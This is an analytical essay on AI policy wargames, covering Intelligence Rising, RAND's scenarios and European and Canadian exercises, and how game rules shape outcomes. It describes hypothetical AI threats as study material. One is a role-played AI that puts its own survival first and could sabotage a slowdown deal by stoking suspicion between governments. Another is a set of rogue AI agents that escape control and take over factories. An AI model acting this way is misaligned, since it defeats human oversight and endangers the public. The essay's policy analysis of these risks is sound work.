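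This cooperation within each bloc has mixed effects on relations between the blocs. A government that controls its companies can make a promise on their behalf and keep it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore think that nationalisation, especially when supported by an international agreement, offers the best chance of a good outcome. But without an agreement, a united bloc is a stronger competitor. In most games the two states raced through their companies, by funding them or buying their services, and in a large minority they raced each other directly. Games in which neither government intervened were no safer. In those games, American companies tended to pull ahead while neglecting safety, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China.

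In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to prevent it from reaching radically transformative AI. In a typical example, China and Tencent learn from public research or from their spies that Alphabet is pursuing such a system. They fear that whoever deploys it first could dominate everyone else permanently, so they launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or, if it succeeds first, to steal the technology.

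Theft of this kind was tempting because, late in the game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in cyber power. A theft on the final turn could turn a race with one likely winner into a race with two, when nobody had time to adjust. Sometimes this prompted the blocs to negotiate, but more often it made things worse. The facilitators also noticed that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up military power, perhaps because players could see armies grow but could expand their cyber forces in private.

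Some attacks were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators never saw a military conflict improve the outcome. Combatants lost data centres, researchers and safety work, and the conflict gave everybody a strong reason to deploy AI systems quickly. Taiwan came up often but seldom decided the result. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade the island and seize its chip factories. The loss slowed American companies but did not stop them, and it left both sides more suspicious.

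Negotiations between the blocs were more frequent when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically. But they usually came late, so the two states had little time and usually failed to find terms that suited both. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly. The facilitator would then privately ask each party whether it was complying or trying to defect. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity tried to defect. In one of the facilitators' examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly keeps advancing it.

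An agreement can survive an attempt to defect. In Intelligence Rising, cheating is harder when the parties have put more effort into verification, the inspections and other checks that show whether everyone is complying. Teams could have made cheating harder by arranging rigorous audits of AI companies well before they needed them, but players rarely gave audits priority. Government teams generally reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or nearing radically transformative AI.

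The company players also did less for safety than their words suggested. They spent a fair amount of time convincing both governments, including the rival one, that AI safety was important, but hoped others would bear the cost. Companies aiming for radically transformative AI put most of their research capacity into building it, then hurried to develop the missing safety technologies at the last minute.

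This makes it less surprising that no team held back at the end, even though many players already knew about the dangers of advanced AI. By then a team had spent the whole game getting to that point, its rivals might have been about to deploy or attack, and there was no later turn in which it could benefit from waiting. In the illustration above, if three teams are ready and one stops, the chance that every system is safe rises only from 51 to 64 per cent, and the team that stops gives up its own victory. The same players might have signed a mutual pause two turns earlier. So the finding is good evidence that people will not stop alone at the last moment while others keep racing, but much weaker evidence about whether governments would agree to stop together when the end of the race is still years away.

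### What went right in the better games

Prospects were best when players recognised early how serious the problem was, built trust over several years of game time and then signed agreements with rigorous verification of both companies and states. In the most successful version, the parties slowed development until they could verify with very high confidence that radically transformative AI would be safe, and nobody managed to cheat.

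Starting early probably helps because nobody knows in the first few turns who will be ahead at the end, so both sides can see some benefit in a rule that restrains the winner. By the last turn, the leader knows that the same rule would make it lose the race. An early start also leaves time to set up inspections before there is much to hide.

Early measures are hard to sustain. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then moved on to other goals. The US team also faced an election every two turns, which the facilitator decided by rolling dice after considering factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president's team often abandoned the previous strategy, and other states could no longer rely on American commitments. How much damage this did depended on how the players chose to portray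 the new president. Any agreement that takes years of trust-building will have to survive at least one such election, and probably more.

China was usually the more reliable partner. Its players tended to put research capacity into safety, or had Tencent do so, and they raised safety with American companies. When China won the race, it had often reduced the safety risks as far as it could. But most players came from Europe and the United States, so this finding partly reflects how Westerners imagine China would behave.

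Teams also found ways to cooperate on safety without a treaty between the great powers. Companies sometimes coordinated their safety research, and in some games governments and companies set up a joint organisation to carry it out. A team can free ride on such arrangements by using the results without contributing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think the arrangements are still worthwhile, provided somebody is willing to contribute more than their share. They also warn against leaving the work until the end, because a laboratory may need time to adapt a safety method that somebody else designed for a different system.

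The most useful idea from these games is an advance guarantee of autonomy, in which each side promises to leave the other's government and values alone if it reaches radically transformative AI first. The facilitators frequently saw excellent safety work come to nothing because the losing state started a conflict to avoid permanent domination by its rival. A believable promise would remove much of the reason to attack, and the facilitators now regard such agreements as often necessary for the best outcomes.

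A promise to respect the losing state's independence can prevent an attack even if that state only partly trusts it. Suppose the state values keeping its independence at 100 and losing it at 0, and values attacking the leader at 40, after allowing for the damage from war and the chance of failure. If it thinks it has only a 20 per cent chance of staying independent by waiting, then waiting is worth 20 and it will attack. Waiting becomes the better choice if the promise raises that chance above 40 per cent.

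Cooperation may be hard to achieve because a country that already has radically transformative AI could break its word. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the parties would need to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves and let one another check those safeguards during development. Rivals would have to cooperate to an unprecedented degree on their most sensitive national security technology.

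The parties would also need to agree on what autonomy means. If China won the race and let Western states keep their governments but not build their own AI systems, those states would have to use Chinese AI, which might follow Chinese rules on censorship and surveillance. If the United States won, China would face the same problem with American AI. Disputes such as those over Taiwan and between the two Koreas also make agreement harder, because a promise to respect a state's autonomy is worth little if the parties disagree about who should govern the territory.

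Running the games over the years made the facilitators more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially with an agreement to protect the autonomy of Western states. They live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but they reasoned that losing the race would be far better than a global catastrophe. Supporters of the preparation view hope games will have this kind of effect, although the change is better evidence of how running a game affects people than of what Washington or Beijing would accept.

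Even the most cooperative games typically ended with a safety roll. Players could improve their odds but not remove the risk, so a game's ending doesn't prove whether they chose well. The agreements that players made and kept are better evidence of cooperation than whether humanity survived.

### An exercise with a player as the AI

Players in the AI Futures Project's exercise also mostly keep developing AI until someone has superintelligence. This similarity to Intelligence Rising adds little evidence, because both groups of designers built fast progress and uncertain safety into their games.

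The exercises differ in how they represent a dangerous AI. In Intelligence Rising it is a possible result of the final dice roll, whereas in the AI Futures Project's exercise a participant plays it. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, took this role in a session with about a dozen people. Others played the US president, the White House chief of staff and, in a single role, the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which AI advanced at the pace forecast in AI 2027. Adler's character became steadily more capable, including in its ability to train even more powerful systems.

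The organisers used dice to set the character's values at the start, because they believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. Adler rolled badly and got a character that was not evil but was to put its own survival above doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

An AI with its own aims makes cooperation between states harder. Teams in Intelligence Rising bargain only with other humans, but in the AI Futures Project's exercise, governments and companies may be relying on a system that would lose from their agreement. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down and replace their current models with safer ones, an AI that put its own survival first would have a reason to sabotage the deal, and the simplest way might be to encourage each government's suspicions of the other. A person playing the AI can try this, but only with human skill. Adler expected a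 real superintelligence to make better plans than he could, so the other players probably faced an easier opponent than the one in the scenario.

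## What officials chose in exercises run for governments

The teams in Intelligence Rising decide in minutes what a real president would first discuss with the defence secretary, the intelligence chiefs and other advisers. RAND's "Day After" exercises simulate that discussion. All the players advise one government, so the results concern what advisers would recommend doing about China, not how China would respond. RAND began the series on its own initiative and invited officials to take part. Public bodies helped organise similar exercises in Europe and Canada, and the White House held one in 2022.

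Players in these exercises rarely seem simply for or against cooperation. In the two RAND scenarios that involve China most directly, their advice about Beijing depended on beliefs that nobody in the room could check.

### Two Moonshots: racing China or coming to terms

Predd and colleagues report on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In turn 1, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company regards as AGI. The players have to decide how seriously to take the Chinese plan and the company's claim.

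Neither claim is easy to check. A $200 billion budget is good evidence that Beijing wants AGI, but poor evidence that it can build it in a year. The American company is asking for help, so it has a reason to overstate what its system can do. Players recognised that they would have to judge both claims, and stressed that the government needs to be able to follow the most advanced AI systems at home and abroad. They also wanted a framework for dealing with the companies that build these systems, which could make collaboration easier as the technology became more powerful.

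Some of the players' advice did not depend on any theory about China. They debated what was holding American AI companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. All of these measures would speed up American AI, so the discussion leaned towards racing before the players had decided whether to race. However, they may have been choosing from options that their fictional staffs had given them.

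Players disagreed mainly about first-mover advantage, the benefit of being the first country to build AGI. The advantage could be brief if the other side copied or stole the technology within months, or lasting if the first country used AGI to improve its weapons, economy and next AI systems too quickly for anyone to catch up. Players wanted the government to be able to tell quickly which situation it faced. Their own views on how long the advantage would last affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make the military relationship with China less stable.

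Players who thought that falling behind China was a bigger danger than any threat AI posed to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China that would protect people in the long run.

A rough calculation shows how these beliefs combine. Let *g* be the amount by which racing raises the chance that the United States gets AGI first, *d* the chance that being first brings a lasting advantage, and *V* the value of that advantage. Let *k* be the extra chance of a catastrophe that racing causes, and *H* the harm the catastrophe would do. Racing is then better than an entente when

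*g* × *d* × *V* > *k* × *H*.

Suppose *g* is 30 per cent, *d* is 50 per cent, *V* is 100 and *H* is 1,000. The left side is then 15, so racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. An adviser who puts the added risk at 1 point would race, and one who puts it at 2 points would seek an entente, even if they agreed about everything else. If both thought the chance of a lasting advantage was only 10 per cent, the left side would fall to 3 and neither would want to race. Small differences on questions that experts cannot settle can therefore reverse the advice. The calculation also assumes that China would accept an entente and keep to it, and a seminar without a Chinese team cannot test that assumption.

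People who expect AGI to bring lasting power but also think that hurrying could be disastrous are in the hardest position. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising hold something like this view, which led them to favour promising autonomy to the losing side. RAND's published takeaways cover players who leaned towards one belief or the other. It would be useful to know what those who held both recommended, since an agreement probably needs their support.

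Players also disagreed about how much time the United States had, partly because they meant different things by AGI. Someone who pictures a very capable office worker can wait for several departments to review the evidence, while someone who expects a system that will soon make itself far more powerful may think a month's delay is fatal. Players who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This is worrying because the government would normally use those procedures to check the company's claim, and the advisers most convinced by the claim have the strongest reason to skip them.

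The exercise does not establish that Washington would pursue an entente if it were persuaded that the safety risk was high. Players gave their beliefs and recommendations in the same discussion, and a player who already wanted to compete with China may have played down the safety risk to justify competing. RAND could test whether beliefs influence recommendations by telling some groups, in a briefing from a source they trust, that AGI would bring no lasting advantage, and telling others that it would. If the groups then gave different advice, their beliefs would be at least part of the reason.

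The takeaways also leave out how many players were on each side and what each group finally recommended to the President. At RAND's usual 10 to 16 players a run, 60 to 96 people would have taken part, and RAND's description fits whether five or 40 of them wanted an entente. If five did, a US government with similar advisers would be unlikely to seek one, whereas if 40 did, a president who favoured talks could easily find advisers to support the idea.

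### Robot Insurgency: fighting China or working with it

Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. China is at first a suspect. In turn 2, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread through digital systems worldwide and started to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

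Smith and colleagues report on four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Every group discussed who had most likely carried out the attack, and the advice about China depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the United States should do | China's part |
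|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

Players considered these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while asking Beijing for close cooperation against an AI that was loose in both countries' networks. The players therefore wanted the government to invest in quickly tracing AI-enabled attacks and telling whether they were deliberate or accidental.

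How sure a president would need to be of China's responsibility before acting against it depends on which mistake would be worse. If mobilising against an innocent China would do three times as much damage as cooperating for a while with a guilty one, mobilising makes sense only if the chance of Chinese responsibility is above 75 per cent. If the two mistakes would be equally damaging, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Better tracing helps because it can move the probability well away from the threshold in either direction.

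Advisers may not wait for that evidence. Players in every run worried about further attacks, and they said not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. The pressure to act is therefore strongest early in the crisis, when the government knows least about who is responsible. In this scenario, the most aggressive early response would have targeted the wrong party.

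RAND's second turn is the same whatever players advise in the first, so a wrong guess had milder consequences for them than it would for a real government. A group of American players can agree that cooperation has become essential without having to win back the partner they threatened a week earlier. In an interactive game, a Chinese team that had just watched American forces move towards Taiwan might reasonably suspect a trick when asked to help shut down networks.

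Players also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning responses that would be useful whoever was responsible. These included strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The label seems fair domestically, but a country preparing for war would also protect its command systems and disconnect its networks. Beijing might therefore see some of these precautions as a threat unless Washington explained them, which is a reason to plan the explanation in advance.

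Once they knew about the rogue agents, every group of players considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They thought it would help to set up a private line of communication about this particular risk before any crisis, so that the two governments could become familiar with the danger and later coordinate a response. Players also wanted plans for bringing in other countries quickly, because they doubted that diplomats could make the necessary contacts from scratch in the time the scenario allowed.

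The same players asked for flexible ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy with the attack, so they did not treat cooperation and confrontation as entirely separate choices. A quiet warning about Taiwan could still allow a joint shutdown of networks, which an all-out mobilisation would probably rule out. Governments that distrust each other do sometimes cooperate on a narrow problem, and they could use a back channel to give a warning and ask for help in the same conversation.

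The runs give hints of what an agreement between governments would have to cover. In every run, players wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could do it. They noted that foreign companies may have made many of the robots used in America, so Washington might need help from abroad even for a shutdown at home. They were also unsure which infrastructure to disconnect first, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors. A government that hasn't decided what to disconnect will find it hard to propose a joint shutdown to another government.

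A ban on AI development would have met opposition even in this crisis. In all four runs, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted plans to keep research and development going during an attack. This matters for any argument that a frightening accident would lead governments to stop AI development, because some advisers would respond by asking for more AI. Those advisers could still sincerely want China's help against the escaped agents.

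The players had less developed plans for dealing with the agents themselves. Every group wanted to counterattack, and players' suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to better understand what might motivate a rogue agent and how to talk to it. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network, which would make ordinary channels unreliable. This may be the report's most practical point for cooperation with China, because a back channel that runs over the same network would fail when both sides needed it.

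Smith and colleagues often report how many groups raised a subject. All four discussed attribution, for example, while two discussed how the public would react and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. These counts are more informative than a general list, but Smith and colleagues do not count how many players preferred each response to China. Readers therefore may not be able to tell a view everybody shared from one that three confident people put forward in each session. Players can also agree more easily that a back channel is needed when no one present has to commit China to answering it.

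RAND plans to vary the scenario in later runs, and may let some players trace the attack quickly and start others with better-protected infrastructure. If groups that learn the truth in turn 1 give calmer advice about China than groups that do not, that would be fairly direct evidence that better tracing makes a mistaken war less likely. So far, that claim rests on what players expected to do with the information.

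### Viral Uplift and the economic scenarios

Viral Uplift had more players than either of these exercises. Shenk and colleagues ran it ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped create, and it causes a global pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

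As in the China scenarios, the players' advice depended on how they judged the technology. They debated whether AI was a force multiplier for biological weapons, meaning it helps people do something they could already do, or a game changer. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. If AI mostly helps trained biologists with access to a laboratory, a government can try to watch a fairly small number of people. If it lets almost anyone make a dangerous virus, there are too many people to watch, and restricting the models looks more attractive. Players recognised that restrictions would also affect scientists and companies with legitimate uses for the models.

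The accidental release makes deterrence harder, because a threat of retaliation can discourage a government from attacking but does little to stop a laboratory from making a mistake. The threat also gives the government responsible a reason to hide what happened. Players had to consider what should count as grounds for escalation. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability, and they also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence work and closer monitoring of who was acquiring the technology.

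The United States could begin most of this work without a treaty. Early warning would still be much better if other countries shared what they detected, but a government that fears retaliation for an accident is less likely to share it. An official planning for this scenario might therefore want to separate the system for reporting outbreaks from the system for assigning blame. This suggestion comes from considering the players' two main concerns together, not from anything they decided.

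RAND's largest published set of games is about the economy and included players from business and civil society as well as government. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, draws on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 using two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and that existing safety nets might not cope. Sytsma concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

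RAND uses "nearly every game" here, a stronger statement of frequency than it gives for most of its findings. It is still hard to learn much from the agreement between games, because RAND designed the scenarios to model severe economic disruption, and people told that AI is disrupting the economy will naturally talk about lost jobs. Safety nets are a better subject for this kind of exercise, since players from government know how long it takes to expand a benefit programme and players from business know how quickly a company can dismiss staff.

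The economic scenarios are relevant to relations between states because they show what else would need a president's attention. A real government can take more than the two actions per turn that Intelligence Rising allows, but a wave of unemployment would still compete with any negotiation over AI for senior officials' limited time.

These four sets of games account for 46 of the hundreds of runs RAND has now held, so the reports leave out most of the discussions. In October 2025 Girven named Cyber Surprise among the scenarios due for a report of their own. RAND may well have published the most interesting scenarios first, or the ones with the clearest lessons. A table listing every run's scenario, number of players and final recommendation would let readers check whether the published scenarios are typical.

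### Three European cabinets

Much of the discussion in the American exercises is about a rival great power. European officials instead dealt with a dangerous AI from a company that their own government had funded. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet, so these results come more directly from officials than the Robot Insurgency results do.

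The crisis involves FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the government has publicly backed and funded. In turn 1, criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would mean admitting that the government had failed to supervise it, and would damage a company the country regards as a strategic asset. The government also depends on the developer's voluntary assessments of how dangerous the model is. Officials worried that these assessments might be biased, and they had no trustworthy way to check them.

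In turn 2, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is just as capable and has few safeguards. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so the government can't stop its misuse by pressuring one company. The measures that officials had just considered for FlowGPT lose much of their value, because restricting FlowGPT would hurt the government's own champion while criminals switched to the competitor.

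This change makes other countries more important, and officials debated how far to cooperate with them. They considered whether to keep threat intelligence, such as information about the attackers and their methods, within small groups of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries.

Sharing threat intelligence with a rival government could protect hospitals and banks in both countries. The rival may be suffering from the same criminals, and it may be the only government able to arrest them or shut down the computers they use. But threat intelligence can also reveal how a country detects attacks and which of its systems are still vulnerable, and a hostile intelligence service could use that information long after the crisis. It would therefore make sense to share some things and not others. A government might, for instance, tell a rival which malicious software to look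 for without revealing how it found the software. Officials would need to decide what to share beforehand, since they would have little time to go through the files during an attack.

Shamir and colleagues do not report which option the officials preferred, or whether the three countries differed. Governments with different relations with Beijing or Moscow might prefer different options, and a disagreement between Paris and Berlin could delay a European response as much as any dispute with an adversary.

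The officials concluded that international cooperation was necessary but that negotiation was too slow for the crisis. They wanted multilateral arrangements that governments could activate quickly. Since they were all playing members of one cabinet, this conclusion presumably reflects their knowledge of real diplomacy more than any bargaining during the exercise. That makes it more credible in one respect, because senior officials know how long international texts take to approve, but the exercise did not test whether a government in real danger might speed up the process.

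The finding agrees with the American requests for a back channel and with the late, failed negotiations in Intelligence Rising. The agreement between the European and American sessions is weaker evidence because both used RAND's method and started players in a crisis already under way. A scenario that begins with an attack and lasts two turns will make almost any negotiation seem slow. The practical advice still holds up fairly well, because agreeing on contacts and procedures in advance takes less work than negotiating a treaty and would help whether the crisis lasted a week or a year.

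Some of the delay was domestic, because officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They wanted independent experts who could evaluate AI models, and they thought governments could use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. A government would need most of these things before it could coordinate with others, since it has to recognise a crisis before it can warn an ally.

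### Exercises in Ottawa and Washington

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa on possible futures for AI up to 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports that about 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. There were no opposing teams, so the results are opinions about what governments should do, not choices made under pressure.

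The organisers considered five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers, and selected five of the 30 combinations as scenarios. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI becomes much more capable but remains below human level, and society becomes vulnerable by depending on it. The other three involve superintelligence: two or more systems that people can control, a single system that people can control, and one that nobody controls.

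The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the security implications of a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that managing the risks will probably require significant international cooperation, including between rival AI powers. Participants' recommendations included arms control agreements among the leading powers, limits on AI in important military decisions, and a ban on developing AGI anywhere until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. One proposal was for protocols on "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", to make war less likely if states did attack one another's AI projects. In Intelligence Rising, runners-up often attacked the leader without any such rules, and the attacks usually made things worse.

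The choice of scenarios probably contributed a lot to the emphasis on cooperation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that the organisers favoured extreme cases because these are harder to deal with and receive less attention. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they think human control of it is highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. Three of the five scenarios were about superintelligence, so a group could hardly avoid discussing cooperation between the countries that might build it. The organisers argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparing. This is a reasonable argument for holding the workshop, but it is not evidence of whether the United States or China would agree to cooperate.

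The report recommends that, if the AI powers are unwilling to cooperate for now, countries like Canada should lay the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later. This would address the problem of slow negotiation that the European officials identified, because a text and an institution would already exist when a crisis changed minds in Washington or Beijing. It might not work, because great powers often prefer agreements they wrote themselves. The workshop's participants could comment on a draft of the report, but it does not necessarily represent all their views or those of their organisations.

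Two weeks after the Ottawa meeting, people at a technology symposium in Washington took part in a simulation that did include a Chinese role. Some participants played American bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, while others played foreign governments, including China's. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the event. The institute is a think tank and held the simulation alongside a Johns Hopkins University conference, not for a government. Participants first received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They then saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and later learned that China might have achieved AGI.

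This scenario combines the central problems of Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots. If an American laboratory has lost control of its system, the government may need China's help. If China has just built AGI, some advisers will want to race harder, and if China interfered with the laboratory, others will want to retaliate. A president might hear all three arguments at once. The Institute for Security and Technology has published the questions that teams struggled with, such as how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but not the decisions they made.

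Its account also identifies no Chinese officials among the players. None of the organisers of these exercises reports that nationals of a rival state played their own government. This is understandable, because American and Chinese officials would speak much less freely in front of each other, but it leaves a large gap. A Chinese official could explain which American assurances Beijing would dismiss, who would have to approve a joint shutdown of networks, and whether anyone would answer the back channel at night.

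One participant, Peter Huang, observed that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations, and thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered the full range of threats. RAND's players repeatedly asked for playbooks. Both views can be right, because a modest playbook listing people to call, systems to disconnect and information that a government may share would be useful in most of the scenarios described here, even if a president could not use one to decide whether to trust China.

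The exercise closest to real decisions was a planning exercise run from the White House Situation Room in 2022. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser to President Joe Biden, assembled officials from across the US government for it. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, they considered how an AI arms race with China might develop, from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, and how the federal government would respond. The public knows less about this exercise than about any of the others because its details and results remain classified.

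These officials could act on what they learned, and they met years before RAND published its first report on an AGI exercise. Sullivan also tried to stop the chip company Nvidia from selling its most advanced products to China, which fits well with expecting an arms race. Without the exercise's results, outsiders cannot tell whether it persuaded officials to restrict the chips, or whether they already wanted to and designed the exercise around the rivalry they expected.

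## How the rules and the scenario shape the result

Outsiders cannot inspect the design of the Situation Room exercise, but the organisers of most other AI exercises have published at least part of theirs. For Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list most of the recurring patterns in their 43 games with the rules most relevant to them. For example, they pair the runner-up's attacks on the leader with the victory conditions, and players' habit of deceiving one another with secret actions. The same players might have produced quite different stories under different rules.

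### What counts as winning

Soft, hard and cyber power all count towards winning in Intelligence Rising, so government teams often try to accumulate them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that players tend to treat one team's gain as another's loss even though no rule requires this. Real governments want power too, but they also want things that a rival can have at the same time, such as economic growth. A scoring system that gives these little weight pushes players towards competition.

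The safety roll makes disaster more likely when several teams deploy. Suppose each team's system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others. Any failure ruins the ending, so the chance of a good ending falls from 70 per cent with one team to 49 per cent with two (0.7²) and 34 per cent with three (0.7³), whatever the players intend. Each system would need an 89 per cent chance of being safe for three teams to have the same chance of a good ending as one.

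Nobody has observed what happens when several countries deploy such systems, so designers could reasonably have guessed differently. Safety might depend on a method that every laboratory shares, in which case either all the systems would be safe or none would. Alternatively, one safe system might be able to contain the dangerous ones.

| Rule for a good ending (illustration) | One team deploys | Two teams deploy | Three teams deploy |
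|---|---|---|---|
| Every system must be safe | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Systems are all safe or all unsafe together | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One safe system is enough | 70% | 91% | 97% |

The players do the same things in each row. Under the rule that every system must be safe, a treaty to build one system jointly doubles the chance of a good ending compared with a three-way race. If one safe system is enough, the same treaty makes a good ending less likely. How often races ended badly is therefore mostly evidence about the rule. We can learn more about the players from how often they chose to race, though players who know the rule may play differently because of it.

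### Secret moves

Teams in Intelligence Rising can act in secret and each turn covers two years, so a team that keeps an agreement may learn of a rival's cheating only when it is too late to respond. Real inspectors would hope to notice sooner. The game's rules therefore make suspicion more reasonable and cheating more rewarding. But they do not explain all of the racing, because technology companies almost always raced even when all research was public.

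When the facilitator privately asks the parties to a treaty whether they are complying, at least one usually tries to defect. That sounds like widespread bad faith, but a fairly low rate of cheating is enough to produce it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each of four parties defects with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one defection is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁴,

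which reaches 50 per cent when *q* is only about 16 per cent. Somebody would cheat in half of all games even though each party kept its word 84 per cent of the time. If "usually" means three-quarters of games, *q* is still only 29 per cent. The facilitators put the question to each party separately, so a count of the individual answers would be much more informative than the number of games in which somebody cheated.

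Asking players whether they will cheat on a treaty probably also encourages defection, because it presents cheating as an ordinary option that they can choose with one word. A real government would need scientists, officials and money to break a treaty, and any of the people involved might refuse or talk to a journalist.

### Fast progress and a late start

The AI Futures Project's exercise takes its pace of progress from AI 2027, as Steven Adler notes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on earlier exercises when they wrote that forecast. Later sessions therefore cannot confirm the forecast's timetable, and a session that ends much like the written scenario adds little support for the forecast.

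Fast progress makes slow work, such as legislation and inspection, less useful to the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed Intelligence Rising to penalize delay, so companies race ahead and create problems unless governments invest early in regulation or foresight. In most games, governments failed to keep up. The players could have acted early and mostly didn't, which is some evidence about people in their position, but the designers determined how severe the consequences were.

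Starting the scenario late pushes players towards emergency measures. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising associate the best endings with several years of trust-building, and a game that opens in the last year before superintelligence leaves no time for that. One recent AI Futures game began about nine months before superintelligence, so if each round covered three months, the players had three rounds to change course.

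RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead because, as Smith and colleagues explain, AI is improving so quickly that they wanted to see what a crisis could look like in the near term. That timeframe suits an exercise about emergency response, but it gives players little chance to show whether they would have supported a treaty several years earlier.

### Few teams

A game with few teams tends to make the world look like a contest between two sides. The standard version of Intelligence Rising has only two governments and two companies, so players have few possible alliances, and national blocs are the obvious ones. No team represents a European government that could offer to mediate, or Taiwan, which could object when others bargain over its chip factories.

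Gruetzemacher and colleagues have some evidence that the small number of teams matters less than it seems. In early free-form games they added other teams, and found that those with neither advanced AI research nor direct authority over it had few useful moves and rarely changed the result much. They argue that the small number of teams reflects a real concentration of power. However, the facilitators decided what the extra teams' moves could achieve, so the trials do not fully settle the question, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend larger wargames with many more actors when possible.

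A game with few players can also make cooperation look easier than it is. If each party to a treaty has a 16 per cent chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection is 50 per cent with four parties and 75 per cent with eight. A real agreement would probably need the support of several countries that make chips or host data centres.

Designers have to simplify the AI side too. One AI Futures game notionally had thousands or millions of AI groups with different goals, but the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so one participant could reasonably concentrate on a handful of groups. These figures depend on a few companies owning most of the computers, and a game with more widely spread ownership would need more AI roles.

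### The facilitator's discretion

When American players in Intelligence Rising try to nationalise a company, the facilitator makes them pass extra checks, which can represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The designers consider full nationalisation acceptable in China but not in the West. China's team nationalised more often, but this result partly reflects the facilitators' view of American and Chinese politics, which may well be right. The facilitators also differed slightly in how they resolved nationalisation and the safety of advanced systems. They acknowledge that, having designed the game, they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

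A facilitator's discretion can affect the result even when the facilitator has no favourite ending. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested this on 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. Each action had a stated chance of success, which the adjudicator turned into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the original die rolls and had different adjudicators set the targets again, so any change in an outcome came from the adjudicator.

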